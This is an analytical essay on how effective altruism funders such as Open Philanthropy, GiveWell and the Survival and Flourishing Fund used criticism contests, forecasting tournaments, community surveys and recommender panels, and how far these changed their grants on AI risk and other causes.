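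The argument over Bates's essay matters more for a budget. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 1% or 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, is about 9%. A funder who maximises expected value and whose grants remove a fixed share of the risk should use 25.5%, because most of the benefit comes in the dangerous case. For a similar reason, one critic said the essay's headline figure should have been the ordinary average of 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla answered that the geometric mean of odds has the better record for combining forecasts from different people, and thought the essay's main mistake was to treat the steps leading to catastrophe as independent.

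### How far the judges moved

The winning essays mostly made AI look less dangerous or further off. A reader, Chris Leong, asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy now was. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view, and that he wouldn't interpret the entries "as collectively moving our views a ton" even for the employees who served as judges. He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's beliefs.

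This is the most direct public evidence of the contest's effect, and it suggests the effect was small. Some beliefs may still have changed, since "a ton" is vague and individual judges may have moved in opposite directions. But the rules based two thirds of the score on changing beliefs, and the best of 135 essays apparently didn't change them much. In the official announcement, Schukraft added that the judges rejected some of the winners' conclusions and sometimes rewarded an essay for stating a wrong position clearly.

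Another reader, Shay Ben-Moshe, asked whether any submission had changed a judge's mind in the ways the rules described. Open Philanthropy could easily have answered by asking the judges for their two estimates again and publishing the new ranges beside the old ones. The announcement gives no new ranges and mentions no grant that the essays affected. Mowshowitz expected most of the entrants' and judges' effort to be wasted, because outsiders didn't know which points the judges had found useful.

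Good Ventures' grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, lists the $225,000 in pr_ize money under risks from advanced AI. The programme being examined therefore paid the people examining it, as was also the case with much of the Global Priorities Institute's funding.

### The forecasting tournament

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament before this award, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, 28 times the contest's prize money.

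The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear war or biological threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts.

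The table combines results from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the institute's later review of the participants' accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first four rows give median forecasts. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
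| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Probability given to AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability given to actual results on four AI measures, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% |

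Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

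In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), some participants blamed the format, describing long threads among mostly anonymous team members, hasty notes and replies that took a week. A commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have been more worried about AI than their fields as a whole. Still, if months of paid argument barely changed either side's views, it isn't surprising that a few essays had little effect on a panel of grantmakers.

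AI then advanced faster than either group expected. AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025, and language models scored higher than both groups had forecast on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all of these. Across the 38 questions with known answers, including ones on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy and whether they thought the long-term risks were high or low.

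These results weaken the tournament as evidence that advanced AI is far away, but they cast less doubt on the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger. Among people who answered a later survey, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups were asked to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do once it existed.

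The tournament has influenced at least some later research, though that doesn't show it changed any AI grants. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, uses the tournament's forecasts as its gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe.

### What a new probability could change

Hadshar also reports that both groups, when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the threats to humanity, gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear war, only when they imagined dividing $50 billion after the tournament in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats. They thought extinction from AI was about eight times less likely than the experts did, but may have still favored AI for extra funding because they thought other funders were neglecting it.

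The probabilities in the contests could hardly make a longtermist favour global health over AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe when they estimated a 4,000-fold advantage for AI safety, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction is almost four times higher. A lower estimate could still move a longtermist's money from AI to pandemics, and a later date for AGI could favour slow research over urgent policy work.

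The same essay could matter more to a donor who counts only people alive today. In the optimistic case calculated earlier, AI safety work saves a life for $1,250. If the work always removes the same fraction of the risk, lowering the estimated risk from 15% to 3% raises the cost to $6,250 per life, which makes GiveWell's top charities the better choice. The contests' factual questions therefore mattered most to donors whose values differed from the Future Fund's.

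Both funders asked only about facts, so the contests couldn't directly test their values. Michael Dickens, commenting on Beckstead and colleagues' announcement, pointed out that someone who agreed with them about AI but showed that another cause was more important would win nothing. He thought the same was true of someone who showed that the fund should work on different aspects of AI, although the announcement had listed that as one of three mistakes the fund might be making. Another critic said the fund just wanted help "tweaking its Gantt chart". Beckstead replied to Dickens that they wanted to start with something they could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

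A commenter called weeatquince listed other arguments that seemed to be excluded, including that longtermism is false, that the long-run future might be bad and so not worth protecting, and that nobody can do much about AI risk. Dickens thought the last of these might have been the easiest way to change the fund's priorities. It would be very hard to persuade the fund to cut its risk estimate tenfold, but an essay might more easily persuade it that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it had assumed. Either change would make a dollar of AI safety work about a tenth as valuable.

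Values did enter through the definition of catastrophe. Suppose AI left everyone now alive safe and comfortable but prevented humanity from ever settling other planets. A longtermist could call that an existential catastrophe, but someone who counts only present people would see little harm in it. When an entrant asked Schukraft about such cases, he said it was debatable whether they qualified and that entrants could focus on more recognisable disasters. So two judges who agreed about everything AI would do could have answered the second question differently. Later contests asked more directly for criticism of values.

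Beckstead's rules also gave less to people who confirmed his views, though such people could still win the $200,000 prize for a standard reference. A reader pointed out that stronger evidence for an existing estimate can also change a budget, because a funder who expects to learn little more has less reason to wait before spending. Beckstead called this reasonable, but he wanted to keep the contest simple and thought the best way to test his beliefs was to see the strongest arguments against them.

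### Funders as judges of their own critics

Beckstead and his colleagues recognised that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit that the spending was a mistake, so they arranged for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters to independently review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000.

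The tournament suggests that this safeguard might not have worked as the fund intended. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. That was already below the 3% that would have earned a sceptic $1.5 million, although the fund's definition of catastrophe was broader. A panel with similar views would have learned little from a sceptical essay, but an alarming one could have raised its estimate a lot. The panel's verdicts also affected only the prizes, so the fund was free to pay a critic $200,000 and keep making the same grants.

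Open Philanthropy had no outside panel of judges. Thorstad asked it to add one, as he had asked the Future Fund to include judges who were less worried about AI. He said a foundation would normally put at most one or two of its own people on such a panel, fill the rest with leading researchers, and allow at least six months for original work. He cited research on group deliberation suggesting that like-minded people who judge their own critics tend to become more confident in their views.

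Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and said his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided against using them. They wanted the essays to change their own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. A commenter called Larks similarly argued that if Open Philanthropy added a social conservative to the panel, an essay might win by appealing to her with arguments that nobody at Open Philanthropy believed, and no grant would change.

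Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that actually are. An outside jury's verdict can be correct and still have no effect, because the people who control the money act on their own beliefs. But Thorstad also has a point, since grantmakers who all share a mistake may repeat it when they read an essay that exposes it. The mixed panel reduced this danger a little, because some of its members worked on global health and at least one put the risk as low as 5%.

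David Mathers suggested that Open Philanthropy commit to acting on the judgment of a diverse outside group. That would tie its funding to an independent view, but the grantmakers would have to accept cuts to a programme they still believed in. Schukraft instead described a separate project in which his colleagues worked directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk, to learn which future developments should change either side's mind.

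## Open criticism contests and opinion surveys

Neither AI contest had a prize for someone who thought longtermism was false. The 2022 Effective Altruism Criticism and Red Teaming Contest welcomed criticism of anything in effective altruism, including its moral assumptions. Red teaming means building the strongest reasonable case against a plan or belief, whether or not the critic agrees with that case. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) announced $100,000 in prizes. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, so a longtermist funder was paying for criticism of its own values.

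The main test was how far an essay changed a judge's mind about something important. The organisers also wanted work that was novel, focused and "constructive and action-relevant". They said they might award another $100,000 for an essay likely to cause a very significant change of course in effective altruism.

The panel began with ten judges, including Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, a research fellow at Longview, and three staff or board members of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped run the contest. At least two judges read each entry, and no judge had a veto.

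The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. They did not award the extra $100,000.

### What the winners criticised

Two of the winning entries were companion essays that shared a prize, so there were 30 prizes. The table sorts them by main target, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Main target | Prizes | Money | Largest prize, or one of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
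| Factual estimates | 8 | $31,000 | Jennifer Lin's review of a report on AI timelines |
| Methods | 7 | $35,000 | Alex Bates's two essays on cost-effectiveness models |
| Basic values | 6 | $33,000 | Lukas Gloor's framework for population ethics |
| Institutions and community | 8 | $20,000 | An anonymous review of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Not public | 1 | $1,000 | A private submission by Nuño Sempere |

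Four of the 30 challenged a premise of the longtermist case for AI work, and together they won $23,000. Most of that went to Gloor, who separates a minimal morality that binds everyone from the larger projects people may choose for themselves. On his view, a funder may devote her money to bringing about a vast, happy future but does nothing wrong if she doesn't. Magnus Vinding criticised MacAskill's argument that it is good to create happy people. Richard Pettigrew set out arguments from risk aversion against maximising expected utility. Thorstad won $1,000 for an early version of his argument about persistent risk, and the judges gave another $1,000 to a reader whose comment answered it.

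Lifland also won $1,000, but his comparison of AI safety with GiveWell's charities didn't attack longtermism.

Two winners wrote about AI directly. Lin questioned Ajeya Cotra's standard report on when transformative AI will arrive, which bases its estimate partly on the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. She pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of algorithms that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search, which weakens the case for treating evolution's computation as an upper limit on what transformative AI would need. Haydn Belfield warned people working on AI safety against convincing themselves that they are in a race with a dangerous rival, as nuclear scientists once did. A funder could accept both essays without changing the size of her AI budget, though she might spend it differently.

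One judge suspected that the essays that went deepest into effective altruism's foundations tended to have the vaguest recommendations, because developing new foundations and also working out their practical implications is a lot of work. If so, a preference for "action-relevant" criticism put critics of values at a disadvantage. These critics still won more than a quarter of the money.

The organisers hoped to meet the winners and help turn their criticisms into changes. The best-documented change concerned treatment for intestinal worms, and no public record connects a winning essay to a decision about AI grants.

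### GiveWell's contest

Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute had criticised GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of deworming. GiveWell's model assumed that dewormed children earn more as adults and that this gain stays constant over time, but the three researchers argued that the gain shrinks. Their essay won $1,000 in the larger contest, and GiveWell later gave their institute another $20,000, partly because the critique had inspired it to hold its own contest. GiveWell roughly estimated that the correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding.

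GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest ran in September and October 2022. Entrants had to find flaws in GiveWell's published cost-effectiveness analyses and propose changes that could alter the results. The contest received 49 entries, and a researcher listed 100 separate suggestions from them to track. Including the $20,000 for the deworming critique, the prizes totaled $119,500, almost the same as in the other contest.

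Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared first place for a critique of GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell expected the critique to change its estimate for one programme by roughly 5% to 10%. An entry on iron fortification in India led GiveWell to recheck how common iron-deficiency anaemia is there, though GiveWell didn't expect its view to change much. Overall, GiveWell thought the entries might shift money between programmes but probably wouldn't add or remove a recommended charity.

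GiveWell (2023) recorded the final deworming correction in its public log of changes that April. The correction lowered the estimates by 10% to 12%. The same log lists a copying error that GiveWell found in its figures for one region of Cameroon, and fixing it lowered that region's estimate by 40%.

The other first prize went to Noah Haber, who argued that GiveWell favoured programmes with uncertain estimates. Suppose five programmes do 11 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, and studies measure them accurately. Five others do 10 times as much, but studies put them at either 5 or 15. A funder who ranks programmes by their estimates will first fund those estimated at 15, although they do less good than the programmes at 11. Haber recommended calculating a range for each programme and ranking programmes by a figure near the bottom of it, such as the 20th percentile.

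GiveWell took a year to answer and rejected the main recommendation. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), it said it already reduced doubtful figures before putting them into its models, so ranking programmes by a low percentile as well would penalise the same uncertainty twice. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on income by 87%. GiveWell agreed to publish more ranges, such as 7 to 27 times the value of cash for bednets in Uganda, which it put at 18 times. It did not expect its grants to change much.

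GiveWell was slow to add even the ranges. An anonymous forum user later asked about them in *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their …*, after counting $438 million in GiveWell grants between January 2023 and June 2024. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, replied that it hadn't yet added ranges for overall cost-effectiveness and should do so. Haber's essay therefore won first prize without changing how GiveWell ranks programmes.

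### Why a published model leaves a trace

Anyone can trace how the deworming critique changed GiveWell's estimate. The critics pointed to one assumption in a public spreadsheet, GiveWell changed it on a known date, and the effect on the result is recorded in the log. Because GiveWell compares programmes with one another and with a funding bar, a 10% difference in the result can alter a grant decision.

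An AI risk grantmaker combines estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, the share of that risk a grant might remove, and the value of what it would save. If an essay persuades her that her estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 10% too high, she may lower it and still fund the same projects. She may also have become more hopeful about the research at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the essay mattered unless she published her estimates beforehand. A 10% correction would also matter little when the effect of the spending is uncertain by a factor of ten.

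GiveWell also chose a contest subject that made success likely. In the comments on *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022), a critic complained that his institute's work on group therapy and subjective well-being seemed to fall outside the rules. Isabel Arjmand replied that GiveWell wanted critiques that were fairly easy to evaluate and especially likely to affect upcoming decisions. The contest is therefore better evidence that an organisation can correct its cost-effectiveness models than that it will reconsider its purpose.

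GiveWell's model also makes its values traceable, because it includes moral weights, numbers for how much GiveWell values outcomes such as saving a life or raising a poor family's income. Two of the eight honourable mentions criticised these weights. Bates, who rebuilt the model, concluded that settling moral disagreements would affect its results more than settling factual ones. An AI funder could similarly publish the weight it gives to future people and show how halving it would change its budget.

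### "Democratising Risk" and the selection of critics

Some critics think that even before anyone enters a contest, people avoid criticism that funders might not accept. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the most influential approach to studying existential risk, which they called techno-utopian and traced to three beliefs: strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being) and transhumanism (which sees value in becoming something more than human).

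The approach's original definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They cited a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accepted that an unpopular view can be true, but thought it risky to rely on a single unrepresentative one when nobody knows which view is right. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to use public deliberation to learn what kind of future the public wants to protect.

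Both critics worked in the field they were criticising. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which, by their count, had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Kemp was at a Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded.

Cremer described the response to her paper with Kemp in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The paper went through 28 versions and was read by more than 20 reviewers. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. Some reviewers improved the paper, but others tried to stop its publication, largely, she wrote, because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately warned that criticising central figures could lead to a loss of funding. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified, but considered it harmful either way.

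Several funders answered in the comments. MacAskill was sorry to hear about the pressure and offered to help pay for critical work on longtermism. Another grantmaker said the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned them about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds was also interested in paying for critiques. These promises were easy to make and couldn't recover criticism that people had already decided not to write, but they were public, and Cremer named no funder in her account who had punished anyone.

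One reader thought the paper got a hostile reception because it was poorly argued. He said it covered too much, often asserted claims with just a citation or two, and ignored the obvious replies. He also argued that funders are right to stop supporting people who consistently argue badly, though he admitted it is hard for someone inside a school of thought to tell a bad criticism from an unwelcome one. Contest judges who mostly share the sponsor's outlook have the same difficulty.

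Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the 2022 contest in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He praised the organisers for paying for public criticism, but argued that they mostly took effective altruism's core assumptions for granted. The judges gave him $1,000, although many of them disagreed with him. Vaintrob and colleagues had said in advance that they weren't trying to look open-minded for its own sake. The panel chose not to require judges to agree, since that would have favoured uncontroversial essays.

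The results give some support to the selection charge. An essay on power in effective altruism won nothing, though one judge thought it deserved at least $5,000. It recommended more democratic decisions about moral questions, a proposal close to Cremer and Kemp's. Another losing essay, published under the name Sven Rone, warned that dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, created conflicts of interest. FTX, whose money paid for the contest, went bankrupt the month after the judges announced the winners.

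Losing proves little by itself, because 310 of the 341 entries lost, and Jan Kulveit won $1,000 for an essay on how funders' money can make things worse. The winners' use of anonymity is more suggestive. Three winners entered from accounts with "anonymous" in their names, and all three criticised organisations or hiring. The winners who attacked longtermist premises used their real names, perhaps because criticising a moral theory seemed less dangerous than criticising an employer.

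Another problem was that most critics made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011, according to a judge who read 170 entries (*What I learned from the criticism contest*). Either the critics hadn't read earlier criticism or nobody had acted on it. The judge announced a public list of valid criticisms that would help show which explanation was right.

### What the community surveys measured

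Contests reveal little about how many people changed their minds. Rethink Priorities regularly asks people involved in effective altruism how highly the movement should prioritise each cause, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. About 3,000 people answered this question in the 2022 wave, according to *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*. The latest wave, from 2024, had about 1,850 responses (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*).

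Support for AI work rose between the two waves, and AI risk is now tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. About 35% of respondents called AI a top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Support for animal welfare also rose, while support for biosecurity fell. Pedersen and Moss report that AI's ratings had been rising since the first survey in 2015, so the increase after 2022 continues an old trend and needs no special explanation.

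Support for longtermism moved slightly the other way. Respondents' average agreement that long-run effects are "the most important consideration" in doing good fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The average was close to neutral in 2024, but respondents were divided between a group that agreed and a group that disagreed.

These results fit the idea that some people now support AI work for the sake of those already alive. One reader asked why the survey treated AI as a longtermist cause when many people expect the danger within ten years. The survey team replied that people who agree with the longtermist statement still rate AI more highly. Those who rate AI highly also want almost twice as much of the movement's money to go to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks. Agreement with longtermism and support for AI work are therefore still connected,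 even though their averages moved in opposite directions.

In 2024 respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad categories. On average they gave about 37% to near-term human causes, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term animal causes. An average can look hedged even if few individuals hedge, and some respondents gave everything to one category. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7%. Pedersen and Moss caution against comparing these shares with the 2022 results, which used a different measure.

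Departures could also explain some of the rise in support for AI work. Suppose 1,800 of 3,000 people favour AI work, and 1,150 people then leave, half of them supporters. The supporters' share rises from 60% to 66% without anyone changing their mind. The surveys draw a new sample each time, so they can't separate this effect from persuasion. A smaller sample also doesn't prove that people left the movement.

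Movement leaders are closer to funding decisions, but there are few of them to survey. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from a leaders' meeting and seven from other organisations. It covered funding needs, useful skills and the value of new staff. In a group of 25, each answer counts for four percentage points, so a survey that size could not detect a change as small as the one in the community's view of longtermism. Even a large change in opinion would not show that anyone had redirected a grant, since most respondents to these surveys do not control a budget.

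## Case records: donor decisions and panels of recommenders

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz control the budget of their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2024 the foundation announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The exits came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not its advisers at Open Philanthropy, and that it was very likely passing up significant chances to do good.

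### What Good Ventures left, and why

Neither organisation published a list of the exits. Berger named only research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally), which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore as a new area. People in the field also named wild animal welfare and invertebrate welfare, including that of farmed shrimp. Some of the exits were in AI. Later statements showed that Good Ventures had also been unwilling to support some right-of-centre AI policy work and some macrostrategy, or research on the largest questions about humanity's future.

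Moskovitz explained the decision in a long public exchange with people in effective altruism. He said his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money. He spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded, which was harder where he lacked conviction. He had thought about insects for a long time and could imagine changing his mind, but he wasn't yet convinced that they deserved attention that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films. But he thought digital minds deserved moral concern and hoped another donor would fund the research.

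Moskovitz also felt responsible for the effects of his donations, and did not want to learn again that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform. Handing the money to an independent regranter would not solve this, because outsiders would still blame him. In 2019 he had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but people in the city still held it against him.

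The exits left the farm animal budget the same size, and money from the abandoned work went to other farm animal projects. But someone with an animal-inclusive worldview, who gives weight to every animal that can suffer, might well rank shrimp above chickens, because shrimp are so numerous and some measures to help them are cheap. Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer act on that ranking with Good Ventures' money, so they were less free to spend the budget according to that worldview.

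A framework that divides money between worldviews still depends on which ones the donor is willing to defend, and these may differ from the ones the donor believes. Moskovitz took digital minds seriously, and under the proportional rule they would have received some money, but he gave them nothing because he did not want the burden of defending the work.

That loss of influence could matter even to a funder who cares only about results. If a $1 million grant for digital minds does 3 units of good but uses up influence that would have done 4 units for AI safety, she should turn it down. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disputed the estimate. He doubted that work on digital minds would hurt anyone's reputation, and thought that avoiding strange ideas would drive away the people who had contributed most to AI safety. Neither of them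 had a measurement. The donor did limit a hedge, but the episode doesn't show that doing so was a mistake.

### Reliance on one donor

Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped create it. He had worked for years on ways to bring in other donors, including SFF and a faster scheme called Lightspeed Grants. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and had discouraged him several times from working on them.

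One reader thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, to pay for them, since a scheme funded by Open Philanthropy would hardly be independent of it. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that he had wanted to attract donors other than Tallinn. He conceded that leaving Tallinn to pay wasn't a crazy decision, but thought the discouragement had done more harm. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility. He said that the field had seemed to be gaining a wider range of donors when FTX started giving, and that he became preoccupied with the problem again once FTX was gone.

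Donors are entitled to decide what they fund, as Habryka himself acknowledged. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* calls it fair for a donor not to fund what he doesn't want to defend, but asks that his grantmakers publish what they would have chosen, so that other funders know where to step in. Moskovitz preferred to reveal less because he expected people to use more detail against him. That makes it harder for new funders to fill the gaps, since a donor who would gladly have paid for shrimp research had to learn of the exit from someone else.

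Other funders filled some of the gaps. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026. But a few months after the announcement, Rethink Priorities still had no secure funding for its other invertebrate and wild animal projects.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed itself and was again open to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, the AI policy work and macrostrategy it had turned down. Berger's update did not mention invertebrates or wild animals. He did not think the change was large in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then and expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. If so, having more donors protected these projects more than any rule for dividing one donor's money.

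### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a panel, rather than a permanent staff, to judge applications. Habryka, Tallinn and the AI researcher Andrew Critch developed its method, the S-process (short for simulation process). According to SFF, the funders always make the final decision.

Tallinn chooses the panel members, called recommenders. Each recommender reads applications and, for each applicant, draws a curve showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do. She sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and the shape of the curve in between. The recommenders then discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

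Software then allocates the budget in steps of about $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and then to the applicant for whom she values the next dollar most. The value she places on an applicant's next dollar depends on how much the applicant has already received, including money from other recommenders.

Suppose that a funder has $280,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally. They draw these curves, each of which falls in a straight line:

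| Applicant | Ann's value for the first dollar | Ann sees no value beyond | Ben's value for the first dollar | Ben sees no value beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | 10 | $200,000 | 4 | $200,000 |
| Policy group | 5 | $100,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Training camp | 0 | $0 | 8 | $200,000 |

Ann and Ben each direct $140,000. Ann gives her first $100,000 to the laboratory, at which point its next dollar is worth 5 to her, the same as the policy group's first. She splits the remaining $40,000 equally between the two. Ben gives everything to the camp. On his own he would have given the laboratory about $27,000, but because of Ann's funding, another dollar there is worth only 1.6 to him by the end, compared with 2.4 at the camp. The laboratory gets $120,000, the policy group $20,000 and the camp $140,000.

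The camp does best even though Ann thinks it is worthless. One enthusiastic recommender can get an applicant funded unless the others talk her out of it. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would change nothing, because they only determine the order in which he spends his own share. The process therefore doesn't need to convert one recommender's numbers into another's. It resembles the moral marketplace in Rethink Priorities' tool.

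But the funder decides the size of each share. If he let Ann direct $180,000 and Ben $100,000, the camp would lose $40,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sat on a panel that distributed $9.6 million in 2021, reported that the recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much as the one with the least.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also describes a simulated recommender whose curves are an average of everyone else's. If it controlled the whole budget in the example, about $147,000 would go to the laboratory, $107,000 to the camp and $26,000 to the policy group. Averaging favours applicants whom several people like moderately, unlike the ordinary process, which favours those whom one person likes a lot. In 2025 the simulated recommender directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, the safety research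 group.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew from a total of $2 million in its late 2019 round to about $24 million across its two rounds in 2024, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and expected to distribute $34.92 million including some early grants. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money from other donors.

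The pledges are meant to make grantees less reliant on SFF, which itself relies heavily on Tallinn. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that he funded $51 million of grants in 2024 and pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. He wanted applicants to raise money from more sources because competition for SFF's funds had become intense.

### Whether the recommenders differ on values

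The 2025 round had three tracks, with six recommenders on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Freedom Track covers ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to give power to people who have little. Applicants could flag their applications for Freedom, Fairness or both.

| Track of the recommenders | Expected budget | Amount they directed | Average per recommender |
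|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the tracks became less meaningful, so they were not strictly separate budgets for different values. Applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from all recommenders. The Freedom Track recommenders must therefore have sent at least $2.17 million to applicants who had not flagged their applications for freedom. They also directed nearly eight times as much per person as the Fairness Track recommenders. The funder's curves determine how much each recommender directs, so the most likely explanation is that Tallinn trusted the Freedom Track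 recommenders more.

The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) show how hard it is to infer values from these figures. MIRI, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, received $1.61 million, $1.56 million of it from the Freedom Track. But two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and in the 2021 round SFF barred recommenders from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest. The Freedom Track may have funded something that other panel members also wanted.

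The Fairness Track gives slightly better evidence of a difference in values. Three organisations on the published list got all their money from it: the AI & Democracy Foundation, a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and a research collaboration at Berkeley. Together they received $506,000, about 1.5% of the total. Other recommenders might have backed even these if the Fairness Track had not funded them first.

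A recommender's curve combines her values with her beliefs about facts. Ann might put the camp at zero because she doesn't care about its aims, or because she shares them and thinks the camp will fail. Readers can't tell which from published grant amounts. The available evidence about the panels suggests that most disagreements are about facts and methods. In 2021 Tallinn asked recommenders to pursue long-term survival and flourishing roughly as he and the other funders understood it. Tallinn had looked for a variety of perspectives, but Mowshowitz, who does not consider himself an effective altruist, thought that most of his fellow recommenders reasoned much as effective altruists do. Most of the money in that round went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism.

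The panels also overlap from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six recommenders, three of whom (Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman) returned to the same tracks in 2025. A longtermist who fears permanent tyranny can also support work on freedom without changing her values.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%. Its author's impression is that earlier rounds supported a wider range of causes, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the author attributes the shift to advances in AI. If that is right, the recommenders were responding to the facts as they saw them, and having several recommenders did not keep the money spread across causes.

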